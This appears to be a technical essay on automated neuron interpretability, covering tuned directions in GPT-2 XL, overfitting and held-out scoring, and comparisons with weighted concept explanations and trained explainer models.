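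Three weights and a constant can reproduce any pattern on these four tokens. In general, a direction with n weights can exactly match almost any pattern on up to n + 1 scored tokens. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, while a top-and-random score on ten texts of 64 tokens uses only 640 tokens. Fitting θ to those tokens alone would give nearly any explanation a score of 1, including one chosen at random. The matrix Σ would then have no inverse, and infinitely many directions would fit equally well.

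The problem can persist even when there are more tokens than weights. Shuffling the simulated activations at random among N tokens would destroy any relation to the text, but n weights fitted to them would still give an average squared correlation of n/(N − 1). The table applies this formula to 6,400 neurons and gives the cost of simulation at Neuronpedia's price for GPT-4.

| Texts of 64 tokens | Scored tokens | Typical correlation with shuffled labels | Cost of simulation |
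|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | 1 | $0.15 |
| 200 | 12,800 | 0.71 | $3 |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 0.32 | $15 |
| 10,000 | 640,000 | 0.10 | $150 |

These correlations apply when the optimiser reaches the maximum. If it stops early, it fits less of the noise but also less of the real pattern.

A direction can therefore score high on the texts used for fitting simply because it was fitted to them. A fair score requires texts that neither the explainer nor the optimiser has used. On such texts, the direction fitted to shuffled labels would score about zero, because nothing it learned carries over to new texts. If a researcher makes many runs and keeps the direction that scores best on the unseen texts, those texts have been used for selection, and the final score requires another set of unseen texts.

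Ridge regression can reduce overfitting. It replaces Σ⁻¹c with (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that penalises large weights. This always has a solution, even with fewer tokens than neurons. When λ is very large, the weights become nearly proportional to c, and the direction adds up the neurons that correlate with the explanation. In the example with P = f + g and Q = g, this limit gives P alone, which scores 0.71. Setting λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to P − ½Q, which scores 0.89, and λ = 0 gives the perfect P − Q. The penalty therefore reduces fitting to accidental patterns, but it also leaves some of g uncancelled.

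A precaution that takes less compute is to estimate Σ from millions of tokens. This requires running only the subject model, because Σ, unlike c, involves no simulated activations. A good estimate of Σ prevents the optimiser from exploiting combinations of neurons that happen to be nearly constant on the scored texts but vary elsewhere. The estimate of c is still noisy when few texts have simulated activations, so testing on unseen texts remains necessary.

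### When the explainer writes again

On fixed texts and with a small enough step size, the direction step cannot lower the score, but the explanation step can. The explainer writes what seems to describe the examples in its prompt without computing the correlation, so the new explanation may predict the direction worse than the old one did.

One safeguard is to score the old and new explanations on the same texts and keep the better one, so that the score on those texts never falls. Asking the explainer for several candidates makes it more likely that one will beat the old explanation. Since the score cannot exceed 1, it must level off, but it may do so at a pair that can't be improved by changing only the explanation or only the direction, even if a quite different pair would score higher.

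Errors in the explanation can also become properties of the direction. For example, GPT-4's explanation of the currency unit from Pythia-70M mentioned only the dollar sign. While the unit stays fixed, this mistake only lowers the score. A direction step, however, uses the simulator's zeros at "£" and "€" as labels. The optimiser adds weight to neurons that separate the dollar from other currencies, and the explanation becomes more accurate because the direction moved to fit it.

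An explanation that is too broad has the opposite effect. OpenAI's team noticed that GPT-4's explanations were overly broad. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the example of a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which "city names" would be a suitable explanation. If the direction were inactive on small towns, a simulator with that explanation would still predict activity at their names, and the direction step would add neurons that respond to them. After a few rounds, the direction might represent cities in general. This would be a success if the aim were to find some direction that fits a short explanation, but not if it were to understand the original direction.

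The alternation by itself also does not favour directions with a single meaning. In the worked example, A + B has activations (4, 2, 2, 0). An explainer shown these numbers could write "violins, and to a lesser extent the number seven and rust". A simulator that followed this explanation would predict something like (10, 5, 5, 0), which has a correlation of 1 with the direction's activations. The score is then perfect, so the optimiser has nothing to improve, even though the direction still mixes three unrelated words. Only the requirement that explanations be short discourages such lists, because a direction in a real layer responds to far more than three words and a short list leaves most of them out.

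### When the top texts change

Updating the direction also changes which texts activate it most strongly, and those texts matter most for the next explanation. The optimiser has compared θᵀa(x) with the simulation only on the texts scored so far, so the new direction may be strongly active on other texts for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The direction A + B − C scores 1 on the four tokens of the worked example, with an activation of 4 at "violin". Suppose another text contains the word "Tuesday", where A and B are both 3 and C is 0. The direction's activation there is 6, higher than at "violin", but the simulator predicts 0 from the explanation "musical instruments". Adding this token lowers the score to 0.40. A new search for top texts would put the "Tuesday" passage first, and the next explanation might be about days of the week.

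*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work by Nanfack and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues showing that explanations based only on the highest activations are not robust and easy to manipulate. It proposes explaining the whole range of activations, in the hope that this is harder to exploit. Tuning a direction puts similar pressure on the top texts, even when nobody is manipulating the explanation on purpose, because the optimiser can freely change how the unit responds to texts outside the scored sample.

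Searching the full collection again after every direction step exposes these failures. The researcher can add the new top texts to the sample, along with the simulator's predicted activations for them, so that the next direction step has to account for "Tuesday" as well as "violin". Over several rounds, the sample accumulates the texts on which earlier directions failed. Because the sample changes, a higher score in round five than in round four may come from easier texts. To tell whether the pair has improved, the researcher needs a sample that stays the same throughout.

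### When different runs find the same direction

Each run of the algorithm yields one direction, but a layer may represent thousands of features. Repeating the algorithm from new random directions does not guarantee new results, because the result of a full direction step does not depend on the direction it started from. Two runs that arrive at the same explanation and use the same scoring texts therefore end at the same direction.

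Unequal variances make such coincidences more likely. Suppose activity in a layer has 100 uncorrelated components along perpendicular directions, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. A random direction of length one gives each component the same weight on average, but about half of its variance comes from the large component. Many random directions therefore have similar top texts, and an explainer will tend to describe them in terms of that component. Rescaling the components to equal variance before choosing the random direction removes this bias at the start of the run, although many runs may still end at some explanations because they are easy to write and to simulate.

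Another approach is to require each new direction to be perpendicular to those already found. After every gradient step, the optimiser subtracts the part of θ that lies along the earlier directions. This works well if the features are perpendicular, but under superposition they overlap. In the two-neuron layer with three features 120 degrees apart, a first run might find (1, 0), the direction of feature 1. The only line perpendicular to it is the second neuron's axis, where the activation is (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃). The second run can therefore find only this mixture of features 2 and 3, and no perpendicular direction remains for a third run.

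Perpendicular directions can also be duplicates. If two neurons always have the same activation, their axes are at right angles but every explanation fits them equally well. The correlation between the activations of two directions θ₁ and θ₂,

θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂),

detects duplicates of this kind, and it requires no simulation. A researcher could discard any new direction whose correlation with an earlier one exceeds a threshold, or subtract a penalty for it from the explanation score during the direction step. A mild penalty leaves room for features that overlap, which a strict requirement of perpendicularity does not.

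## Do tuned directions score better than single neurons?

Atkinson and Feucht report that the tuned directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. At a correlation of 0.718, the simulated activations account for about 52 percent of the variance in the real ones, compared with 2 percent at 0.147.

The neurons in layer 10 do not seem to have been unusually easy to beat. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, gives an average neuron score of 0.15 for the whole model.

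The gap is large, but the directions were tuned for a high score, while the neuron average includes every neuron in the layer. Optimising a measure can also make it less informative, as *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) concluded about other metrics for judging explanations. A fair comparison has to separate the benefit of combining neurons from the benefit of searching for a high score.

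### The best neurons

According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average tuned direction's score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 percent of neurons. The remaining 1.5 percent score higher, which amounts to about 4,600 neurons across the model, or 96 in layer 10 if the percentage is the same there.

Someone who wants only one unit with a good short explanation could find one by trying neurons at random. If each has a 1.5 percent chance of scoring above 0.718, the chance that at least one of k neurons does so is 1 − 0.985ᵏ.

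| Neurons tried | Chance that at least one scores above 0.718 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 46 | 50% |
| 200 | 95% |

This lets us compare the two methods at equal search effort. Suppose a tuning run takes ten rounds, with one new explanation in each. For the same number of explanations, a researcher could explain ten random neurons and keep the best one, which would score above 0.718 about one time in seven. Tuning would still score higher in most such comparisons, but its advantage would be smaller than the two averages suggest. If a run took 200 rounds, the best of 200 random neurons would usually score higher than the tuned direction.

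The highest-scoring neuron needs to be scored again on new texts, and so does a tuned direction picked from several runs. An average for tuned directions should include every run.

However, picking the best neurons leaves most of the layer unexplained. The 6,400 neurons together specify the layer's activity completely, so their average score reflects how well explanations work for the whole layer. An average over tuned directions covers only the directions the runs happened to find. Ten runs that all ended at directions for months of the year could have an excellent average score and still explain almost none of the layer's activity.

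Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.718 but not how many directions they averaged. The average shows that well-explained directions exist, but it doesn't measure how much of the layer they cover. A researcher could measure coverage by using linear regression to predict all the layer's activations from a set of tuned directions, then repeating this with an equal number of the best neurons.

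### One neuron or many for the same explanation

A more direct test compares the direction with a single neuron using the same explanation. After a tuning run, the researcher already has the explanation's simulated activations and the stored activations of all 6,400 neurons, and can find the neuron that correlates best with the simulation without calling a language model again. The difference between this neuron's score and the direction's score is the gain from combining neurons.

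In the earlier "violin" example, neurons A and B each scored 0.577 with the explanation "musical instruments", and the direction A + B scored 0.816, an improvement of 0.24. If another neuron in the layer had responded to "violin" alone, it would have scored 1, and the direction would not have scored higher.

This baseline also involves a search, since the researcher picks the best of 6,400 neurons, but it can overfit much less than a tuned direction can. Suppose the simulated activations are shuffled among 12,800 tokens. If the tokens and neurons were independent, the best-matching neuron would have a correlation of about 0.03 with the shuffled values, while a direction with 6,400 freely chosen weights would reach 0.71. The neuron and the direction must therefore both be scored on texts that were not used to choose them.

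### How much of 0.718 could come from fitting?

OpenAI tested explanations of neurons on excerpts withheld from the explainer, as Lee and colleagues describe. Tests of tuned directions must use excerpts withheld from both the explainer and the optimiser.

Whether 0.718 is impressive depends heavily on this point. If it were a score on the texts used for fitting, its meaning would depend on how many tokens there were. Statisticians correct for the number of fitted weights with the adjusted R²,

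1 − (1 − r²)(N − 1)/(N − n − 1),

where r is the correlation on the fitting texts, N is the number of tokens and n is the number of weights. The square root of this quantity estimates the correlation that the best possible direction would have over all texts of the same kind. With r = 0.718 and n = 6,400, the estimate is 0.18 for 12,800 tokens, 0.68 for 64,000 and 0.71 for 640,000. The formula assumes that tokens are independent and that the optimiser reached the maximum. Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so the real correction would be larger.

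A score on unseen texts needs no such correction. If measured this way, the result would be strong evidence that the layer contains directions matching short explanations, regardless of how the optimiser found them.

Scoring the top and random texts separately, for both directions and neurons, would also show whether the tuned directions' advantage extends to individual words.

Tuned directions and neurons also need to be scored with the same explainer, simulator and collection of texts. For sparse autoencoder features, van der Ben and colleagues found that such choices account for most of the variation in scores. The corpus also affects which features can be scored, which introduces a small selection bias. In one experiment, they made five random draws of ten texts from a feature's 100 most activating texts, and generated and scored a new explanation for each draw. Repeating this for tuned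 directions and neurons would show how much of the gap between their scores depends on which texts the explainer was given.

### Tuning to the wrong explanation

Tuning a direction to match deliberately wrong labels can show how much of a score comes from the search itself. One way to create such labels is to swap the simulated activations between texts, which is possible if all the texts have the same length, such as 64 tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar values, and swapping whole sequences preserves this pattern, while shuffling individual tokens would destroy it. Any correlation that the optimiser then achieves on the fitting texts is mostly overfitting.

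Swapping explanations between runs is a poor control if the optimiser then runs to convergence. On a fixed set of texts, the best direction depends only on the explanation, so two runs that swapped explanations would also swap directions, and their average score would stay the same.

Swapping the explanations while keeping the directions fixed is more useful. Suppose one direction scores 0.72 with its own explanation, "legal terminology", but only 0.05 with "musical instruments", the explanation from another run. The first explanation is then specific to that direction. If the two explanations were "formal writing" and "official documents", the swapped scores might be nearly as high as the originals. An average of 0.72 would then show little about what distinguishes one direction from another.

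A researcher could skip the explainer and tune directions to phrases taken from a source such as an encyclopedia's index. Scores as high as 0.718 would show that the layer contains enough information to predict many properties that people can describe, and that a high-scoring pair can be found without reading the top texts of a random direction. The explainer might still be useful for choosing which properties to look for, since its explanations start from what activates the layer.

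### Directions that nobody tuned to an explanation

Using directions other than single neurons does not seem to be enough to raise scores. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scored several kinds of direction in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M using OpenAI's method. These included directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which chooses directions to make their activations as statistically independent as possible. Neither set outperformed the neurons.

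The average score for PCA directions can depend heavily on which components it includes. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but the later ones were no better than neurons. The experiment scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind and took the top directions for PCA. A sample of 40 would therefore consist mostly of the most interpretable components, while the first 40 neurons are an arbitrary selection.

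Learned directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Part of this advantage might have come from the negative offset and ReLU that follow each learned direction, which set weak activations to zero. However, when the replication added a similar offset and ReLU to the random directions, their top-and-random scores did not change noticeably. Without the offset, the learned directions still scored higher on this measure, but they became almost useless for predicting variation within random texts. Paulo and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared autoencoder features with neurons, keeping only the most active neurons at each token so that both were sparse.

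GPT-2 passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear function that brings most negative values close to zero. A tuned direction adds up the values of thousands of neurons with no such step afterwards, so it may pick up many small, irrelevant activations. This puts Gao's directions at a disadvantage, which makes their high average score more notable.

### A comparison in an image network

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in image networks by clustering activations. They used the interpretability score only to judge the results, which avoids one of the main problems with the OpenAI comparison.

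They worked with ResNet50, a convolutional network that classifies images. It computes each neuron's activation at many positions in an image, so they averaged over positions to get one number for each neuron and image. They scored a direction by finding the five images in the dataset that activated it most and averaging the similarity between them. This average, which they called the interpretability index, doesn't use a written explanation.

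The index can use any measure of similarity. The simplest one in the study gives two images a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same category and 0 otherwise. If a neuron's top five images are three cars and two cats, four of the ten possible pairs match (three pairs of cars and one pair of cats), so the average similarity is 0.4. A direction whose top five images are all cars has an average similarity of 1.

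For most of the analysis, the researchers measured image similarity with LPIPS, which passes both images through another trained network and compares their activations at several layers. Two images with similar textures and shapes can be close by this measure even if they show different objects.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgement using data from an earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants in that experiment saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a simple program make the same choice by picking the image most similar, by LPIPS, to any of the nine strongly activating ones. In the early layers of a ResNet50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the program predicted the participants' choices with an AUC of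 up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was weaker in later layers.

This moderately supports the index. The participants judged only single neurons, so their answers do not directly confirm that people find the clustered directions easier to understand. The check also tested only the similarity measure, on a choice between two images, and not the index itself.

The main comparison used layer 1 of a different ResNet50, trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The layer had 256 neurons. To find other directions, the researchers ran K-means on the layer's activation vectors, one per image. This algorithm divides points into K groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The direction from zero to each centre became a candidate direction.

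With 256 groups, K-means gave as many directions as there were neurons. The K-means directions had a higher interpretability index than the neurons. They also did better than PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that builds activations from parts with no negative entries. A sparse autoencoder came closer, with a best average of −0.0188 compared with −0.0159 for K-means, on a scale with arbitrary units where higher is better. Using 128 or 512 groups made little difference.

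The researchers also examined images that produced less extreme activations. It was harder to predict which of these images would activate a unit more strongly, both for neurons and for K-means directions, but the directions still scored better. The gain was largest when the program compared average colours and smallest when it compared categories. So the directions were better mainly at grouping images that look alike, and less so at grouping images of the same kind of object.

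K-means has a built-in advantage on this index because it optimises something closely related, though not the index itself. A neuron's top images need to have only that neuron's high activation in common, while images that strongly activate a direction from a group centre tend to have similar activations across many neurons. Early layers respond to colours and textures, so images with similar activations there usually look similar, which is what LPIPS measures.

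Combining neurons without clustering gave mixed results. For each of the 32,640 pairs of neurons in a layer of 256, the researchers added the two standardised activations and compared the sum's index with that of the better neuron. Most sums scored worse, but a good fraction scored better. The neurons that were hardest to interpret alone had the most to gain. Because the best pairs were selected from so many, their gain could be partly luck. Choosing pairs on one set of images and testing them on another would show how much.

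The study's control with an untrained network is a bigger problem for treating the result as evidence of learned features. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a network with random weights, the K-means directions were already more interpretable than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar gap in an untrained language model. Directions can therefore score higher than neurons because of the structure of the data and the method, even when the network has learned nothing.

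Training did change what the units responded to. Colour best predicted which images activated a neuron or direction in the untrained network, but the image's category was a better predictor in the trained one. A fair comparison for Gao's directions would also involve tuning directions in an untrained copy of GPT-2 and examining both the scores and the explanations. If the explanations were about individual words in the untrained copy but about meanings in the trained one, that would suggest the model had learned something, even if the scores were equal.

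### Newer language models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Gao's tuning experiment on a newer language model. Later research has more often kept the activation or direction fixed and improved the explanation. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains explainers on autoencoder features and tests them on 1,550 features left out of training. It also tests them on whole activation vectors and on the differences between activations for paired texts. One of its scores is the correlation between real and predicted activations.

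Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that learns to reconstruct activations from their descriptions and needs no labelled features. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they applied it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Their results show that descriptions of activations in much larger models can be informative, but they did not test whether tuned directions score better than single neurons in those models.

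Repeating the experiment on a newer model would take more data than the original. An MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, more than twice as many as a layer of GPT-2 XL, so keeping the correlation with shuffled labels down to 0.10 would take about 1.4 million scored tokens, or 22,400 texts of 64 tokens. Simulating them with GPT-4 would cost about $336 per explanation at Neuronpedia's price.

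## Can a better explanation do the same for a single neuron?

Gao's algorithm raises the score mainly by changing the unit. Researchers have also tried keeping the neuron fixed and improving its explanation. They have revised explanations after testing them on new texts, let explanations include several concepts with different weights, and trained language models to write better ones.

### Revising against counterexamples

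An explainer given only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly cannot tell how broad the pattern is. If all five excerpts describe goals in football matches, "sport" and "football goals" fit them equally well. A passage about tennis would distinguish between the two, but if the neuron doesn't activate on tennis, the excerpts won't include one.

In its work on GPT-2, OpenAI therefore asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to an explanation, then revise the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. This raised the scores, as did using a more capable model to write the explanations, although even GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

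Counterexamples are more useful when they are close to what the explanation describes. A report of a missed penalty tests "football goals" much harder than a recipe does. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for such close negatives, and also divided explanations into components so that a polysemantic feature need not fit one phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly divides explanations of neurons into parts, refines each part using the neuron's activations, and achieves higher correlations than a single attempt. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* has language-model agents form hypotheses and run their own experiments. It hypothesizes that some features seem impossible to explain only because earlier studies allowed one attempt.

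More experiments on a neuron do not guarantee a better explanation. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V generates or edits images, measures how strongly a neuron responds, and plans its next experiment. Oikarinen and colleagues compared MAIA with other methods by showing people an explanation and 15 inputs and asking which inputs contained the concept. MAIA did not outperform simpler methods, and correlation scores were about 0.2 at best. The researchers attributed this partly to MAIA's focus on the highest activations, which made its explanations too specific.

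### Why the top activations are not enough

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng had already measured how much the highest activations matter. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 image classifier to zero, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the size of the changes, starting with the highest activation.

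| Images included, from the most activating down | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

MILAN, an earlier explanation method, looks only at a neuron's top 15 images. Each of these accounts for about nine times as much of the neuron's effect as an average image, but together they account for almost none of it. The totals ignore whether a change helped or harmed the network, so thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones. The result therefore doesn't show that the rest of the effect follows a pattern anyone could describe.

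A better explanation does the same for some neurons. One neuron in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An explainer given only the images that produce the strongest responses would miss the dog-like animals.

### Explanations as weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a short list of concepts, each with a weight. The explanation for the snow neuron begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". For concepts c₁, …, cₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ, the predicted activation on an image x is

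s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + … + wₘP(cₘ | x),

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. This makes the simulator's job simpler than in OpenAI's method. It only has to judge whether each concept is present, and the weights determine how strong the activation should be.

The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The researchers adjusted SigLIP's outputs to agree with labelled images. With SigLIP, the possible concepts included 6,800 English nouns and the labels from two image datasets.

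To choose the concepts, the method first fits a linear regression that predicts the neuron's activation from all the candidates, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It then builds a shorter list one concept at a time. Each time, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the prediction too little, then refits the weights without the penalty.

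This regression predicts a neuron's activations from the concepts, reversing the direction step of Gao's algorithm, which predicts the simulated activations from the neurons. In the earlier "violin" example, neuron A responded equally to "violin" and "seven", and the explanation "musical instruments" scored 0.577. The weighted explanation "2 × musical instrument + 2 × number" predicts A's activations exactly, so it scores 1. The tuned direction A + B scored lower, at 0.816, but its explanation used only one concept.

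Overfitting is also a smaller problem here. The method fits at most ten weights to 35,000 images, whereas a direction in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 weights. With shuffled activations, ten concepts chosen in advance would reach a correlation of about 0.02. Searching thousands of concepts would raise the correlation, but it should stay below 0.1. The researchers also set aside 10,000 images for testing.

A second SigLIP model acted as the simulator on those images. The table gives the average correlation across all neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network. CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods, describes each neuron with a single phrase.

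| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted, human labels | Weighted, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Weighted explanations roughly doubled the correlation in most networks. The SigLIP version might have gained from using similar models to write and test the explanations, but its advantage remained when the researchers used a simulator from a different family. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of naming more concepts.

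Still, a correlation of 0.38 leaves 86 percent of the variance unexplained. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real activations in ResNet-50 with predicted ones, the weighted explanations scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. A score of 1 means the replacement does not change the network's loss, and 0 is the score for always predicting the neuron's average activation. The correlations are not comparable with OpenAI's top-and-random scores, because these tests used all the held-out images, which is harder than using a mix with many top-activating ones.

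### Choosing from many descriptions

A short explanation can also improve if the explainer gets more attempts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce used this approach in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because both can be large.

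For one neuron in the last layer, the explainer produced five descriptions. Three named topics such as technical terms, official documentation or stability, and none scored above 0.08. A fourth, about certain capital letters such as "A" and "B", scored 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to spelling, which is easy to miss when the excerpts are in several languages and on unrelated subjects.

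Keeping the best of k descriptions requires scoring all k. At Neuronpedia's price for GPT-4 simulation, scoring 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron would cost about $6.9 million. Choi and colleagues instead trained a much smaller simulator by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 at every token. They trained the first version on randomly chosen descriptions, many of which were poor. They then used it to pick the best description of each neuron in a new sample, and trained the final simulator on those.

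The researchers also fine-tuned the explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it to produce the best one directly. Without fine-tuning, it would have needed about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned version's best of 50. For the full set of neurons, they took the best of 25. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

To compare these descriptions with human ones, an expert from the research team described 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same kind of excerpts as the explainer and could check a description's score and revise it, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. On new texts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

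The simulator had learned from descriptions much like the automated ones, which may have favoured them. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with no extra training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the others, and the automated descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. Much of the 0.61 therefore depends on a simulator that has learned how descriptions relate to activations. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator may rely on patterns that a human reader would not understand.

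Selecting from 25 descriptions inflated the scores only slightly. On average, the chosen descriptions scored 0.04 lower on new texts than on the texts used to choose them. Selecting from 25 descriptions is much milder optimisation than fitting thousands of weights.

Transluce's average score of 0.61 is far above the 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, and not far below the 0.718 for tuned directions. However, the scores are not directly comparable, because Transluce used 20 top-activating texts and five random ones, a different network and a trained simulator. Its result shows that many single neurons have a short description that fits their strongest activations. It is less clear how well these descriptions fit weaker activations. Some of the neurons that the researchers labelled as being about the Bible also activated on unrelated text.

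### Explainers that read the direction itself

All these methods infer a unit's meaning from the inputs that activate it. Some newer explainers receive the direction itself instead. A direction in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions as the vectors the model computes for its tokens, so researchers can insert it into a language model at a token's position and train that model to describe it. Once trained, the explainer can describe a direction without a search for the texts that activate it most.

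*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, uses existing explanations to train an explainer model. The researchers took directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from Llama-3.1-8B and their Neuronpedia explanations. Training raised the probability that the explainer, given a direction, would write its explanation word for word.

An explainer built from the same Llama model reached an average correlation of 0.45 on directions left out of training. Reusing the explanation of the most similar training direction gave only 0.34, so the explainer had learned to do more than copy the closest match. It also scored slightly higher than the Neuronpedia explanations it was trained on, which reached 0.43, perhaps because mistakes in individual explanations partly cancel out over many examples.

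Li and colleagues found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. Given whole activation vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, an explainer built from that model scored 0.50, while one built from Qwen3-8B scored 0.21. Part of this advantage probably comes from the explainer sharing a coordinate system with the model it explains. An explainer built from Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.13 when it learned to translate between the two models' vectors during training, but 0.34 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand.

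The explainer's training still rewards it for copying labels, including vague ones. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, added a signal from the network under study. After a first stage of training on Neuronpedia's explanations, the explainer writes several candidates for each new direction. Another language model writes texts to match each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. The researchers then pair the highest-scoring candidate, y⁺, with a clearly lower-scoring one, y⁻, and train the explainer to minimise

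−log σ(β [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

Here p is the probability the explainer assigns to a candidate, p₀ is that probability before this round of training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the formula responds to changes from p₀. The loss falls when the better candidate becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers ran two rounds, and the second round used candidates from the improved explainer.

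For one direction in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's explanation was about web development and programming instructions, and a text written from it did not activate the direction. *SAEExplainer*'s explanation was about the Dart programming language and some of its libraries. A text written from that one produced an activation of 136, while the highest on record at Neuronpedia was 81. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, texts written to activate a direction succeeded 58 percent of the time with *SAEExplainer*'s explanations, 56 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 34 percent with Neuronpedia's default explanations.

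That test is close to the quantity that training rewarded, so some improvement is unsurprising. The reward also doesn't penalise explanations that are too narrow. For the currency unit from Pythia-70M, "the dollar sign" would earn a high reward because texts with dollar signs activate it, even though the explanation omits the pound and the euro. That omission would lower a correlation measured over varied texts. He and colleagues name two other limits. The method needs more computation than a single attempt, and they tested it only with explainers that have the same architecture as the network under study.

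In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) returned to imitating Neuronpedia's explanations, but first removed those that were vague or poorly supported by the example texts. They inserted each direction at one layer of a Gemma 3 model and trained only the layers after it. With 48,000 examples, the 27-billion-parameter model's explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 percent of new directions that met the same quality standard, up from under 2 percent before training. Results were worse for smaller models and later layers, and each figure comes from a single training run.

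The trained explainer also worked on directions from a second autoencoder for the same layer. It could explain directions from a smaller Gemma model too, using a linear map between the two models' activation spaces, though not always better than an explainer trained for that model. Agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations is an imperfect test. One direction was consistently most active at the word "forever". Neuronpedia's explanation was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained explainer's was simply "forever", which fits the evidence better.

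Meng and colleagues also inserted two directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, and got "love of coffee". This is a sensible description of an activation that contains both features, but it would poorly predict when the combined direction is active, because a weighted sum can also be high when only one of the features is present. An explainer that reads vectors therefore has to learn which inputs activate a direction, as well as what the direction adds to the network's activations.

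All three studies trained their explainers on directions from sparse autoencoders in the residual stream. They show that a language model can learn to describe a given direction, but not that the same training would work for polysemantic MLP neurons.

### Simpler words or the network's own units

A weighted explanation adds complexity to the description, while a tuned direction adds it to the unit being described. The weighted explanation uses up to ten concepts and ten weights to describe an existing neuron. A tuned direction can have a three-word explanation, but specifying the direction takes 6,400 weights, and the list of neurons that produce its activation is hard to read.

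Whether to tune a direction or find a better explanation for a neuron depends on the question. Someone who wants to detect text about musical instruments can use a tuned direction without understanding each neuron in it. Someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer may need explanations of the units that computed it. Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons can account for some behaviours as compactly as autoencoder features. To understand such a set, a researcher needs to know what those neurons do, even if their explanations are long, and a tuned direction elsewhere in the layer would not help.

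Longer explanations have diminishing returns. Adding a concept can never worsen the fit on the training inputs, so a long enough list would predict almost anything without usefully explaining what the neuron does. A comparison between neurons and directions should therefore allow both the same number of concepts. For a fixed list of concepts, canonical correlation analysis finds the weights on the concepts and the neurons that make the two weighted sums correlate most. The result would score at least as high on the training inputs as changing either set of weights alone, but it would have the drawbacks of both methods, a longer explanation and a unit that the network does not have.

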